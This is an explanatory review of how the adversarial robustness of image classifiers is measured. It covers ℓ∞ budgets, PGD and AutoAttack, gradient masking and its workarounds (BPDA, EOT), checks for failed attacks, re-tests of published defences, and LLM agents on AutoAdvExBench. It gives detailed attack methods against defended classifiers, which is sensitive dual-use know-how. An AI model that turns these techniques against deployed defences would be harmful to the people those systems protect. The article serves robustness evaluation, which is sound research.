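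The team called an attacked image valid if at least two of the four people labelled it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid. In 39% of those, the classifier and most of the people gave the same wrong answer, because the attack had produced a recognisable object of another class. The rest showed no clear object.

Invalid images made up 28% of the classifier's adversarial error. Excluding them raises its robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%. If the people would have labelled the other 7,371 attacked images correctly, their average accuracy on the whole test set would be 90.46%. A classifier that uses the same visual information as people therefore probably could not score 100%.

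The three labellers, all from the research team, are a small and not very independent sample. They also made mistakes on the originals, so some of the 727 images may have been unclear before the attack. But the attack was designed to fool the classifier, and one aimed at people might find label-changing perturbations for more images.

A later test supports the same conclusion, but the evidence is much weaker. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, reports showing a lecture audience two images attacked at 8/255, with a short list of classes to choose from. Most people chose "road" for an image that was originally of a house, and "mountain" for one that was originally of the sea. Fort had picked the two images as examples, so they don't show how often attacks at this budget change what people see. Both studies used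 attacks on classifiers designed to be robust, and attacks on ordinary classifiers may produce such images less often.

For CIFAR-10, a budget of 8/255 nearly meets the condition on labels. The shortfall matters little when comparing a classifier at 45% with one at 60%, but more near the top of a leaderboard, where invalid images make up a growing share of the remaining errors.

### The case for a fixed budget

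Carlini and colleagues defend fixed budgets for a different reason, which is that a scientific claim must be falsifiable, meaning that some experiment could contradict it. Designers who claim only that their classifier is "robust to small changes" can dismiss any successful attack as too large. But if they claim that it keeps 60% accuracy at 8/255 in ℓ∞, one attack within that limit that lowers accuracy to 50% proves them wrong.

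An attack that exceeds the budget does not refute the designers' claim of robustness within it. Carlini and colleagues concede that ℓp budgets match real threats poorly, but still consider them worth studying because a classifier that fails under such small changes will almost certainly fail under more realistic attacks.

A dispute over a defence called "Ensemble everything everywhere" illustrates this argument. Its designers, including Fort, claimed robust accuracies of 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100. Another team published an attack that brought accuracy close to zero. Fort found in the code that each of the attack's 20 rounds measured the 8/255 limit from the previous round's output instead of the original image, so the total change could reach 160/255. The other team acknowledged the mistake, and its revised paper, *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere"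 Defense* (2024), reports robust accuracies of 11% on CIFAR-10 and 14% on CIFAR-100. Only the revised attack refuted the original claim, and without a stated limit there would have been no way to tell it from the first.

A shared budget also makes results comparable, which a leaderboard such as RobustBench depends on. Croce and colleagues wanted the budget to match the one that designers had trained their defences for. They criticised an earlier benchmark, DEEPSEC, for testing defences under other threat models and with excessively large perturbations.

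### Why 8/255 and not another value

Liang, Liang and colleagues (2023) object in *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* that the condition on labels "can also support using other values". They found no rigorous justification for the usual budgets and suspect that researchers chose them purely by experience.

The objection is sound, because if no change of up to 8/255 alters a label, then no smaller change does either. The condition can therefore rule out budgets that are too large but cannot select among the rest. Choosing the largest budget that meets it would give the hardest fair test, but that budget differs from image to image. It is probably below 8/255 for most of Bartoldson's 727 invalid images and may be well above 8/255 for many others.

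Any stated perturbation budget makes a robustness claim testable, and any shared budget makes results comparable, so 6/255 would have served as well as 8/255. Testability and comparability are good reasons for researchers to keep using 8/255 now that hundreds of results exist for it, but they aren't evidence that, for a traffic-sign classifier, 8/255 separates the attacks that matter from those that don't. Carlini and colleagues themselves say that a suitable distance and budget may vary considerably with the task.

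The choice of budget is partly arbitrary, and the ranking of two models can change with ε, so a conclusion is more convincing if it holds at more than one budget. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) used 4/255 for its main experiments and repeated some of them at 8/255. The robust models became slightly less accurate on unaltered images, but the overall pattern stayed the same.

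## Running a strong attack and checking that it worked

For a given distance and budget, measured accuracy depends on how well the attack searches within that limit. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* warns that the result is particularly sensitive to the attack's settings and details of its code.

### Projected gradient descent

Most evaluations start with projected gradient descent (PGD), the attack that Mądry and colleagues used for both training and testing. For an ℓ∞ budget, each iteration applies the formula

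xₜ₊₁ = Π[xₜ + α × sign(∇L(θ, xₜ, y))]

Here xₜ is the altered image after t iterations, ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the image's colour values, α is the step size and Π is the projection back into the budget. The attack runs as follows:

1. Start at a random point within the budget.
2. Compute the gradient and keep only its signs. The sign is +1 where raising a colour value would increase the loss and −1 where lowering it would.
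3. Move every colour value by α in the direction of its sign.
4. Return any value that is now more than ε from the original to the limit, and any value outside the valid range to that range.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for a set number of iterations, then start again from other random points.

With a budget of 8, a colour value of 120 on the 8-bit scale must stay between 112 and 128. If the step size is 2, the random start is 125 and the sign is positive, the value goes to 127 and then to 129, which the projection cuts to 128. If the sign later turns negative because other pixels have changed, the value moves back to 126.

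Using only the gradient's signs suits an ℓ∞ budget, which lets every input value change by the same amount regardless of how much it affects the loss. For an ℓ2 budget, the attack divides the gradient by its ℓ2 norm, so the values that affect the loss most change the most.

The panda attack took a single step of size ε. That would be the best possible attack on a linear model, whose gradient is the same everywhere. A deep network's gradient changes as the image changes, so PGD takes smaller steps and recomputes the gradient before each one.

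The usual loss is cross-entropy, −log p, where p is the probability the classifier assigns to the correct class. To get p, the classifier computes a raw score for each class, called a logit, raises e to the power of each logit, and divides the result for the correct class by the sum of the results for all classes.

Random restarts guard against an unlucky starting point. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starts on each of several images. The runs ended at points far apart, but their losses were very similar, with no outliers. From this they conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would find a much higher loss than PGD, though they conceded that isolated maxima with higher loss might exist.

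### The four attacks in AutoAttack

Croce and Hein argue that PGD's fixed step size is a weakness because the best value varies between models and the step size doesn't adjust when the loss stops rising. In their experiments, the loss levelled off after a few iterations for most step sizes, so a high iteration count is weak evidence that an attack is strong.

Their replacement, Auto-PGD (APGD), starts with a step size of 2ε and checks its progress at set points. It halves the step if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving. After each halving, it continues from the best image found so far. This lets the attack explore the permitted region with large steps before refining the result with smaller ones.

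AutoAttack combines two versions of APGD with two older attacks:

- APGD with cross-entropy runs for 100 iterations and accepts any wrong label.
- APGD with the "difference of logits ratio" (DLR) uses a loss that still works when the cross-entropy gradient vanishes. It aims in turn at the nine wrong classes with the highest scores.
- FAB, which *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) introduced, looks for the smallest change that causes an error.
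- Square Attack uses no gradients. It tries random changes, up to 5,000 per image, and keeps those that help.

Each part can fail badly on a model where another succeeds. Three CIFAR-10 classifiers that Croce and Hein tested, published by Pang, Chan and Xiao with their colleagues, show this most clearly. The figures are accuracies in per cent:

| Classifier | No attack | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | FAB | Square Attack | All four |
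|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pang | 93.52 | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 |
| Chan | 93.79 | 2.06 | 0.53 | 58.13 | 71.43 | 0.26 |
| Xiao | 79.28 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 |

An evaluator using only cross-entropy would have called the Pang classifier almost perfectly robust. The DLR version was the most reliable single attack, never more than 12 points behind the best of the others. Square Attack was the best or tied for best on all nine MNIST models.

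### How a search fails

A defence can make its gradients useless and so stop gradient-based attacks without removing any adversarial examples. This is called gradient masking. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes three ways a defence's design can cause it, and a remedy for each.

Some defences include a step that has no useful gradient. Suppose a defence rounds every colour value to the nearest multiple of 10. A tiny change usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero, but a change of 8 can move the value to another multiple. The attacker can run the defence as normal but, when computing the gradient, treat the rounding step as if it returned its input unchanged. Athalye and colleagues call this Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). Each gradient is slightly wrong, so the attack often needs more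 iterations, but the errors tend to average out. Removing the step works much less well, because the attack then targets a different model.

Other defences are random. Some, for example, shift or rescale each image by a random amount before classifying it. A gradient computed for one random draw may point the wrong way for the next, so attackers average the gradient over many draws, a method called Expectation over Transformation (EOT). Croce and Hein averaged 20 gradients at every step when they attacked randomised classifiers. They also left out the FAB attack because its images lie so close to the decision boundary that a slight random variation can undo the error.

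A third group of defences passes the image through a network many times, often to "clean" it before classification. The gradient is then a product of many factors, and it can become too small or too large to give the attack a usable direction. For example, fifty factors of 0.5 multiply to about 10⁻¹⁵, and fifty factors of 1.5 multiply to more than 600 million. The attacker can avoid computing a gradient through the cleaning process by searching only among images that the process leaves unchanged.

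Gradient masking can also arise unintentionally. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness testing, cites evidence that the well-established training method TRADES masks gradients at some batch sizes and learning rates.

#### Losses close to zero

Rounding in computer arithmetic can have the same effect. The cross-entropy gradient shrinks along with the probability the classifier assigns to the wrong classes. With two classes, if the correct class's logit is 20 higher than the other, that probability is about 2 × 10⁻⁹. Multiplying both logits by 10 doesn't change any predictions, but it widens the gap to 200 and lowers the probability to about 10⁻⁸⁷. Standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds that number to zero, so the gradient is zero and PGD doesn't change the input.

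Croce and Hein found this in a classifier from Atzmon and colleagues, where almost every entry of the gradient was zero. APGD with cross-entropy lowered its accuracy only from 81.30% to 79.67%, while the four attacks together lowered it to 40.22%. Dividing the logits by a constant before computing the loss was enough to make PGD much more effective. The DLR loss avoids the problem by using a ratio, which in its untargeted form is

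DLR = −(z_y − z_other) / (z₁ − z₃)

Here z_y is the logit of the correct class, z_other is the highest logit among the other classes, and z₁ and z₃ are the highest and third-highest logits overall. If the logits are 12, 9 and 6 and the correct class has the logit 12, the loss is −(12 − 9)/(12 − 6) = −0.5. Logits of 120, 90 and 60 give the same loss.

In *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025) rescale the logits by the gap between the top two before computing cross-entropy, with a factor chosen to minimise rounding error. They report stronger attacks than with the DLR loss on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

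PGD can overstate robustness even when a network has no defence. In *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods*, Lee and Chandrakasan (2020) attacked an ordinary CIFAR-10 network at 4/255, and PGD left 6.26% accuracy. They then attacked the images that PGD had failed on again, this time targeting the second most likely class so that the loss was no longer near zero, and accuracy fell to 0.10%.

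#### Too few iterations and the wrong loss

An attack may also stop too early. Lee and Chandrakasan trained one network with an increasingly strong penalty on large weights and another without any penalty. After five iterations of PGD, the penalized network had 7.11% accuracy and the other had 0.12%, so the penalty seemed to help. After 100 iterations, the penalized network's accuracy was below 0.1% as well.

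Even a perfect search can fail if it maximises the wrong quantity. Suppose an image has two permitted versions. In version A, the classifier gives the correct class a probability of 0.40 and two wrong classes 0.30 each. In version B, it gives the correct class 0.45 and one wrong class 0.55. Cross-entropy is higher for A (0.92) than for B (0.80), but the classifier labels A correctly and B wrongly. An attack that maximises cross-entropy would therefore return A and be counted as a failure, even though B is misclassified.

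Xia, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Error in Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, found such cases, which they call gradient traps, when attacking an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model. For some images the loss rose as much as in successful attacks, but the probability was spread over many classes and the predicted label stayed the same. A loss equal to the highest wrong-class logit minus the correct-class logit avoids this mismatch, since it is positive exactly when the classifier is wrong.

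### Checking the attack

Evaluators can look for signs of these failures. Carlini and colleagues recommend several tests, most of which compare an attack with one that should be weaker or stronger.

1. Increase the budget in stages. The success rate should never fall, and accuracy should reach zero once ε is large enough, since an attacker with no limit can always succeed. If accuracy levels off above zero, the attack is faulty, and its result at 8/255 is unreliable too.
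2. Compare the iterative attack with a one-step attack. The iterative attack should succeed more often. If it doesn't, it is probably stuck at a local peak or has a coding error. A plot of the loss at each iteration helps to find the cause, and a smaller step size may help if the loss jumps up and down.
3. Compare the white-box attack with attacks that don't use the model's gradients. One option is a gradient-free attack such as Square Attack. Another is a transfer attack, in which the evaluator makes adversarial examples for a similar undefended model and tries them on the defended one. A white-box attacker could use the same images, so if they succeed where the white-box attack failed, the defence is probably masking its gradients.
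4. Double the number of iterations. If the success rate rises, the attack had not finished and the reported accuracy is too high.
5. Try a few hundred thousand random changes on each of about a hundred images. If they reveal errors that the gradient-based attack missed, that attack needs improving.
6. Switch off parts of the defence, for instance by fixing its random choices at one value. If the attack still fails on a model that should now be vulnerable, the attack is probably not working correctly.

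The third test should be done image by image, because a white-box attack can have the higher success rate overall and still fail on images where a transfer attack succeeds. The fourth test can take many iterations. Carlini and colleagues say that white-box attacks at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet generally finish within 100 or 1,000 iterations, but in some cases attackers have needed a million.

A failed test shows that something is wrong with the attack but not how far off the accuracy figure is. For the Pang classifier, the error was 89 points. For the Xiao classifier, where Square Attack beat both versions of APGD, an evaluator who relied on the DLR version would have been off by at least 13.8 points.

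#### Planting an adversarial example

Another way to test an attack is to run it on a problem with a known answer. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, modify the defended model so that an adversarial example certainly exists, then check whether the attack finds it.

One way to check an attack is to build a new two-class model for each test image. The model keeps every layer of the original network except the last, and a new last layer is trained to tell copies of the image with changes well inside the budget from at least one copy with a change of exactly ε. The copy at the edge of the budget is then an adversarial example for the new model. The check also includes a random search with about as many tries as the attack had, because passing the test means little if random guessing passes it too.

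The original evaluations of 11 out of 13 published defences failed this test, while stronger attacks that broke the same defences passed it. A failure means that the attack could not have distinguished a weak defence from a strong one, so the published accuracy is no evidence of robustness, but it does not prove that the defence is weak.

### Six indicators of attack failure

Comparing several attacks takes time and doesn't always identify the fault. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2022), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, instead inspect the attack while it runs. Each of their six indicators points to a particular fault and a repair:

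| Indicator | When it triggers | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient is zero or computing it causes an error | Approximate the faulty step with BPDA |
| Unstable predictions | Tiny random changes to the image alter the loss by 10% or more on average | Average over random changes with EOT |
| Silent success | The attack found an adversarial example but returned a later image that is not one | Return the best image found |
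| Incomplete optimisation | The last 10 iterations account for at least 1% of the total improvement in the loss | Use more iterations or larger steps |
| Transfer failure | The altered image fools the stand-in model that the attack used, but not the defended model | Attack the complete defence |
| Unconstrained attack failure | The attack fails even with no limit on the change | Choose a different loss |

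Silent success was a common programming mistake. Pintor and colleagues found it in the PGD implementations in the four most-used Python libraries for such attacks.

Indicators of attack failure were applied to the original attacks on seven published defences, with 100 test images for each defence. At least one indicator triggered for every attack. The models' accuracy was between 32% and 95% under the original attacks, and between 0% and 9% after the attacks were repaired.

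The weaker attacks failed for different reasons. Defensive distillation, which trains a network in a way that produces extreme logits, had 95% accuracy under attack because the gradients were numerically useless. Computing the loss directly from the logits reduced this to 1%. An ensemble defence had 48% accuracy under 10 iterations of PGD and 0% under 100. A defence that compressed images as JPEG files had 74% accuracy because the attack did not account for the compression, and 1% once it did.

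As a control, Pintor and colleagues ran PGD on an undefended network and on one trained on adversarial examples. No indicator triggered for either network, and their accuracies under attack were 0% and 48%, respectively. At least in these cases, the indicators can therefore be used to distinguish a sound evaluation with a high accuracy from an unsound one.

The results for six more recent robust models are harder to interpret. Both versions of APGD triggered the last indicator on every model because, even with no limit on the perturbation size, they failed on between two and ten of the ten images checked. Pintor and colleagues conclude that all these evaluations are unreliable. The failures show that the attacks get stuck, but not that they missed adversarial examples within 8/255. The team did not build improved attacks on these models to check.

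### Why a fixed set of attacks is not enough

According to Carlini and colleagues, the most important part of an evaluation is the adaptive attack, which is built for the particular defence. A new defence may stop existing attacks by accident, because researchers developed those attacks and their settings against earlier defences.

In the previous experiment, repairing the attack greatly lowered the measured accuracy of two defences. One defence uses detectors to reject suspicious images. Against one of these detectors, APGD with DLR left 68% accuracy because it did not avoid rejection, while an attack repaired for this defence left 1%. APGD could not compute gradients through the JPEG defence's compression, so Pintor and colleagues ran it on the undefended network and transferred the images. This left 51% accuracy with cross-entropy and 70% with DLR, compared with 1% for the adapted attack.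 They used only two of AutoAttack's four parts, so the complete set might have lowered accuracy further.

The DLR loss was designed to prevent one kind of failure but caused another. The defence Deep Neural Rejection gives nearly equal scores to all classes for unusual images, which makes the denominator of the DLR ratio extremely small. Attacking this defence with the DLR loss left 20% accuracy, while attacking it with cross-entropy left 2%.

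In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) lowered the accuracy of all 13 published defences they studied, although nearly all the designers had already tried adaptive attacks. A common mistake was to reuse an attack that had beaten an earlier defence without changing it to fit the new one. The team needed no new techniques, but no single strategy would have worked on all 13, so they say adaptive attacks "cannot be automated".

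They first read each defence's paper and code for reasons it might still be vulnerable. They then attacked the complete defence, or the one or two components it depended on, with the simplest method that might work. They spent much of their effort finding a loss for which a higher value always means a stronger attack.

One useful way to attack a defence that detects adversarial examples is to pick an ordinary image of another class and alter the input until it produces the same internal values in the network as that image. The classifier then tends to give the input the other image's label, and the detector has little to distinguish the input from an ordinary one.

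The argument for a fixed set of attacks is that adaptive attacks depend on the skill and effort of whoever designs them. Croce and Hein found that even researchers who tried to follow Carlini and colleagues' guidelines could overestimate robustness. AutoAttack needs no tuning, so two teams testing the same model should get nearly the same figure. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) cites AutoAttack's fixed settings and variety of attacks as reasons for its popularity.

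Croce and Hein call their AutoAttack a minimal test, not the ultimate attack. It now displays warnings when it encounters randomness or zero gradients, and RobustBench flags a model if its accuracy is lower under Square Attack than under the gradient-based attacks. An evaluator who sees any of these warnings still has to build an adaptive attack. Low accuracy under AutoAttack is enough to refute a claim of robustness, but high accuracy supports the claim only if attacks built for that defence have also failed.

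### What passing every check leaves open

An attack can pass every test above and still miss adversarial examples. Carlini and colleagues say that some completely ineffective defences probably satisfy all their recommendations. Most of the tests compare attacks with one another, so they cannot detect a weakness that all the attacks share. A planted adversarial example may also be easier to find than those the original model already has.

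More computing power helps only up to a point. If one random start in a million leads PGD to an adversarial example, 100,000 restarts will all miss it about 90% of the time. The losses Mądry and colleagues recorded would look just as tightly grouped even if such a hard-to-find example existed.

Only a proof can put an upper limit on how much an attack missed. One of the MNIST models that Croce and Hein tested came with a proof that its robust accuracy was at least 93.32% at ε = 0.3. AutoAttack reduced the model's accuracy to 93.96%, so it missed adversarial examples for at most 0.64% of the test images. For most CIFAR-10 models at ε = 8/255, no proof guarantees accuracy close to the measured value, so how much the attack missed is unknown.

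## How published figures fared against later attacks

When no proof of robustness is available, later attacks on the same defence give the best evidence of how much its original evaluation missed. Several teams ran such tests between 2016 and 2020. They generally kept the perturbation budgets the defences' designers had chosen, so the drops in accuracy came from better search for adversarial inputs. Some reported accuracies fell almost to zero, while others fell by only a few points.

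### Defensive distillation

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, proposed training a network on another network's output probabilities instead of on plain labels. During training, both networks divide their logits by a constant called the temperature. The finished network skips this division, so if it was trained at a temperature of 100, its logits are far larger than usual and its probabilities are almost exactly 0 or 1.

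Distillation cut the success rate of a targeted attack from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10. The attack on MNIST could change at most 112 of a digit's 784 pixels. In July 2016, Papernot and McDaniel reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* that the defence also withstood the one-step attack from the panda example.

That same month, Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, trained their own distilled MNIST network and attacked it successfully 96.4% of the time within the same 112-pixel limit, changing about 36 pixels on average. Their main change to the attack was to divide the logits by the temperature before computing the gradient, which made the gradient useful again. Against an ordinary network, the attack succeeded 86% of the time and changed 45 pixels, so distillation had not made the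 network harder to attack. The comparison slightly favours the ordinary network, because Carlini and Wagner had tuned the attack for distilled ones.

In a later paper, Carlini and Wagner reported three attacks that succeeded on 100% of images, with or without distillation. These attacks search for the smallest change that works, with no fixed limit on its size, so the 100% figure is not comparable with 0.45%. In *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017), the defence's designers acknowledged that attackers could now evade it and proposed a revised version.

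### Re-tests of conference papers in 2018 and 2020

To check whether distillation was an isolated failure, Athalye and colleagues re-tested all nine defences accepted at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven of them masked their gradients, and the team broke six of those completely and one partly.

The 13 defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke in 2020 came from three leading conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. They failed even though evaluation practice had improved. Nearly all designers tried adaptive attacks by 2020, up from one third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. The designers of 12 of the 13 defences confirmed the results.

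The table gives examples from both re-tests, with ℓ∞ budgets. All are for CIFAR-10 except random resizing, which is for ImageNet.

| Defence | How it works | Budget | Reported accuracy | After re-test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding (2018) | Turns each colour value into a row of 0s and 1s | 0.031 | 50% | 0% |
| PixelDefend (2018) | Moves the image towards more typical ones | 0.031 | 46% | 9% |
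| Random resizing (2018) | Rescales and pads the image at random | 0.031 | 32.8% | 0% |
| Cascade adversarial training (2018) | Trains on adversarial examples made for an earlier model | 0.015 | 16% | 15% |
| Error-correcting codes (2020) | Combines many two-way classifiers | 0.031 | 57% | under 5% |
| Ensemble diversity (2020) | Trains several networks to differ in their wrong answers | 0.01 | 48.4% | 0% |
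| Asymmetrical adversarial training (2020) | Uses a separate detector for each class | 8/255 | 55% | 37% |

Other defences in the two re-tests were evaluated with different measures. One detector, which its designers said would catch 71.4% of attacks at 8/255, caught none. Another defence's designers claimed over 75% accuracy on MNIST with 55 altered pixels, but Tramèr and colleagues fooled it by altering a median of only 14.8 pixels, about the same as for an undefended network. Defense-GAN, the one Athalye and colleagues broke only partly, kept 55% accuracy on MNIST.

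Breaking a defence sometimes took little more than a longer search. The original evaluation of the ensemble ran attacks for only 10 iterations. Tripling the step size lowered the ensemble's accuracy from 48% to 26%. Accuracy fell to 20% with 50 iterations and 10% with 250, and running the attack three times on each image reduced it to 7%. Tramèr and colleagues then used an attack that starts from a heavily altered, misclassified image and moves back towards the original. After a few repetitions, accuracy was 0%.

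Some of the original papers contained warning signs. The paper on the error-correcting defence reported nearly 40% accuracy at ε = 0.5, but an attacker with that budget can turn every image the same grey, which limits accuracy on ten equally common classes to 10%. The thermometer encoding paper reported that a version with adversarial training had 80% accuracy under its own white-box attack but only 67% under a transfer attack, a sign of masked gradients.

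### What adversarial training contributed

Several of the broken defences combined a new component with adversarial training, Mądry and colleagues' method of training on adversarial examples. Re-tests showed that the component added little or made the model less robust:

| Added component | Reported accuracy | After re-test | Adversarial training alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | 80% | 30% | about 50% |
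| ME-Net, which deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image | about 50% | 32% | over 40% |
| Mixup inference, which blends the image with others and averages the results | about 57% | 43.9% | 42.5% |

A new component can make adversarial training less effective by weakening the attack used to produce the training examples. The network then learns to resist only weak attacks. The most extreme case was k-winners-take-all, which keeps only the largest values in each layer of the network. The adversarially trained version had a published accuracy under attack of 50.0%, which fell to 0.16% under a later attack.

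Adversarial training on its own held up much better. In 2017, Mądry and colleagues reported 45.8% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Athalye and colleagues measured 47% in 2018 and could not refute the claim. In 2020, Croce and Hein listed the model's reported accuracy as 47.04% and measured 44.04% with AutoAttack. The 45.8% and 47.04% figures probably come from different training runs, because the clean accuracy Croce and Hein listed also differed slightly from the one in the original paper. In April 2026, 44.04% was still the lowest accuracy that RobustBench listed for this model.

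Athalye and colleagues recommended a set of checks for masked gradients and noted that Mądry and colleagues had already run all of them. The published accuracy of cascade adversarial training also held up under later attacks, but it was low to begin with. At the same perturbation budget of 0.015, ordinary adversarial training had over 70% accuracy.

*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) still describes adversarial training as empirically robust. It also lists serious drawbacks: the method scales poorly to large models, lowers clean accuracy and does not protect against other kinds of change.

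### The AutoAttack re-test

Croce and Hein re-tested many more models, running AutoAttack on 49 deterministic models from papers at recent machine-learning and computer-vision conferences. For 48 of them, the measured accuracy was lower than the reported accuracy. The drop was more than 10 points for 13 models and more than 30 points for 8. The remaining model's measured accuracy was 0.03 points higher than reported, and its designers had used an attack with 180 restarts that took much more computation than AutoAttack.

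For the 25 CIFAR-10 models tested at 8/255, the results fall into two distinct groups. Sixteen models ended less than 6 points below their reported accuracy, while the other nine lost between 11.5 and 40 points. Some examples, in per cent:

| Designers | Reported accuracy | Under AutoAttack | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qin and colleagues | 52.81 | 52.84 | +0.03 |
| Carmon and colleagues | 62.5 | 59.53 | −2.97 |
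| Mądry and colleagues | 47.04 | 44.04 | −3.00 |
| Zhang and Wang | 60.6 | 36.64 | −23.96 |
| Pang and colleagues | 31.4 | 0.00 | −31.40 |
| Zhang and Xu | 68.7 | 36.45 | −32.25 |
| Wang and Zhang | 66.9 | 26.93 | −39.97 |

The highest reported figures were especially unreliable. Four of the top five fell by 24 to 40 points. The model with the best published accuracy, 68.7%, turned out to have an accuracy of at most 36.45%. The model from Mądry and colleagues ranked 17th of the 25 by reported accuracy but 10th under AutoAttack. When some evaluations are much weaker than others, a ranking by reported accuracy tends to put the most overestimated models near the top.

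Adversarial training did not guarantee a reliable figure. Croce and Hein found that the most robust models used variations of it, but so did some models whose accuracy fell sharply under later attacks. One example is Wang and Zhang's model, trained with a method they called "bilateral adversarial training".

A better way to tell the groups apart is to check whether different attacks agree. For the sixteen models with small drops, the cross-entropy version of APGD came within 9 points of the best single attack, and within 4 points for all but one. For seven of the nine others, it was at least 13 points off, which suggests that those models' gradients were a poor guide to adversarial examples. This attack alone lowered the remaining two models' accuracy to below 9%, so the designers' own attacks had been too weak.

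Randomised defences did worse. Croce and Hein ran nine tests on them, some of which repeated a model at a second budget, and in seven tests accuracy was more than 10 points below the published figure.

### Whether the re-tests chose weak defences

In their 2018 re-test, Athalye and colleagues included every ICLR defence that met their criteria. This largely avoids the bias that may arise when researchers choose to re-test defences they already suspect, which would make published figures look less reliable than they are. However, nine papers from one conference are a small sample.

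Tramèr and colleagues selected defences that each illustrated a different idea, and left out any they expected to fail in the same way as one already chosen. They published the results for every defence they selected. They also initially expected asymmetrical adversarial training to withstand their attacks, so they weren't choosing only easy targets. But selecting for different ideas left few ordinary variants of adversarial training in the sample, and the figures for that kind of defence have usually held. The 13 breaks in 13 attempts therefore probably overstate the failure rate among all published defences.

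Croce and Hein's sample contained many such variants, and 27% of the models lost more than 10 points. That share may be too low, since AutoAttack can miss what an adaptive attack would find. It was tested on four of the defences that Tramèr and colleagues studied, and only partly succeeded against two that Tramèr's team had broken completely. Some designers did not reply to Croce and Hein or could not supply a model or code, so it is unknown how their defences would have done.

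Publication may bias the record in the other direction, because attacks that fail to lower a defence's reported accuracy are less likely to be published. As a rough estimate, a reader in 2020 who knew nothing else about a defence should have assumed at least a one-in-four chance that its reported accuracy was more than 10 percentage points too high.

### RobustBench in April 2026

On 2 April 2026, the top CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench at a perturbation budget of 8/255 was the one from Bartoldson and colleagues whose attacked images people relabelled. It had a robust accuracy of 73.71% and clean accuracy of 93.68%. RobustBench listed no lower robust accuracy for it from any other attack.

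Three other highly ranked models had lost several points in re-tests. Each adds a component to an existing adversarially trained model. MeanSparse suppresses small variations in the network's internal values, and the stable neural ODE adds a layer that solves a differential equation. The figures are robust accuracies in per cent:

| Model | Without the component | With it, under AutoAttack | With it, lowest known |
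|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, added to the top model | 73.71 | 75.28 | 73.10 |
| MeanSparse, added to a 2023 model | 71.07 | 72.08 | 68.94 |
| Stable neural ODE, added to a 2021 model | 66.56 | 71.28 | 64.20 |

Under AutoAttack, each component seemed to raise accuracy by 1 to 5 points. Under attacks better suited to the component, all three models were less accurate than the originals. For MeanSparse, this attack was APGD with an approximate gradient for the new component (BPDA). For the neural ODE, adding adversarial examples made for the original model was enough. RobustBench does not date these re-tests, but the MeanSparse paper appeared in June 2024.

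These errors are much smaller than most from 2018 and 2020, but large enough to change the ranking. The first MeanSparse model would be in first place if ranked by its AutoAttack figure.

For 94 of the 98 defended models on the leaderboard, the lowest known accuracy is within half a point of the AutoAttack result. The leaderboard does not show how many of these models anyone has tried to break with an adaptive attack, so this agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The k-winners-take-all model has the largest gap between the two figures. Xiao and colleagues reported 52.4% accuracy for it, AutoAttack lowered this to 18.50%, and 30 restarts of Square Attack together with APGD lowered it to 7.40%.

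RobustBench also generally excludes models that have zero gradients, use randomness or run an optimisation loop while classifying. Its maintainers say that such defences often only hinder gradient-based attacks, and argue that with these restrictions evaluators can mostly estimate robustness accurately without adaptive attacks. The leaderboard's record is therefore weak evidence about defences it excludes or has never tested. "Ensemble everything everywhere", whose claimed accuracy fell sharply in 2024, is not on the leaderboard.

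### Re-testing by language-model agents

Adaptive attacks take a lot of expert time, which limits how many defences are re-tested with them. Language-model agents, which write and run code over many steps, could reduce the expert time needed. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) found that their strongest ensemble of agents broke 87% of exercise-style defences but only 37% of defences in real research code.

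In an earlier version of the paper, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) describe how they built the benchmark. They searched 612,495 papers and selected 211 that proposed varied defences and had public code. They could run the code for 46 of these, which gave 51 implementations. The 24 exercises came from a Google self-study course, whose creators had rewritten published defences to make them simple to analyse.

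An agent receives the defence's code, a perturbation budget and 1,000 images, and must return altered images within the budget. The budgets are the usual 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and 0.3 for MNIST. A defence counts as broken if its accuracy under attack is less than half its clean accuracy.

This threshold measures how much damage an attack does, so the 37% does not estimate how many published figures are false. One model in Croce and Hein's re-test had a reported robust accuracy of 41.4%, slightly less than half its clean accuracy of 83.11%, so an attack that only confirmed the reported figure would count as a break. A model with 90% clean accuracy that fell from a reported 80% to 50% would not count as broken, although the reported figure would be badly wrong.

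The agents' failures are also weak evidence of how robust the defences are. In the earlier version, the best single model on real code was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which broke 11 of the 51 implementations. Of its 40 failures, 29 came before it had a version of the defence with usable gradients. None of the models tested broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of the TensorFlow programming library, because they kept calling functions that version did not have.

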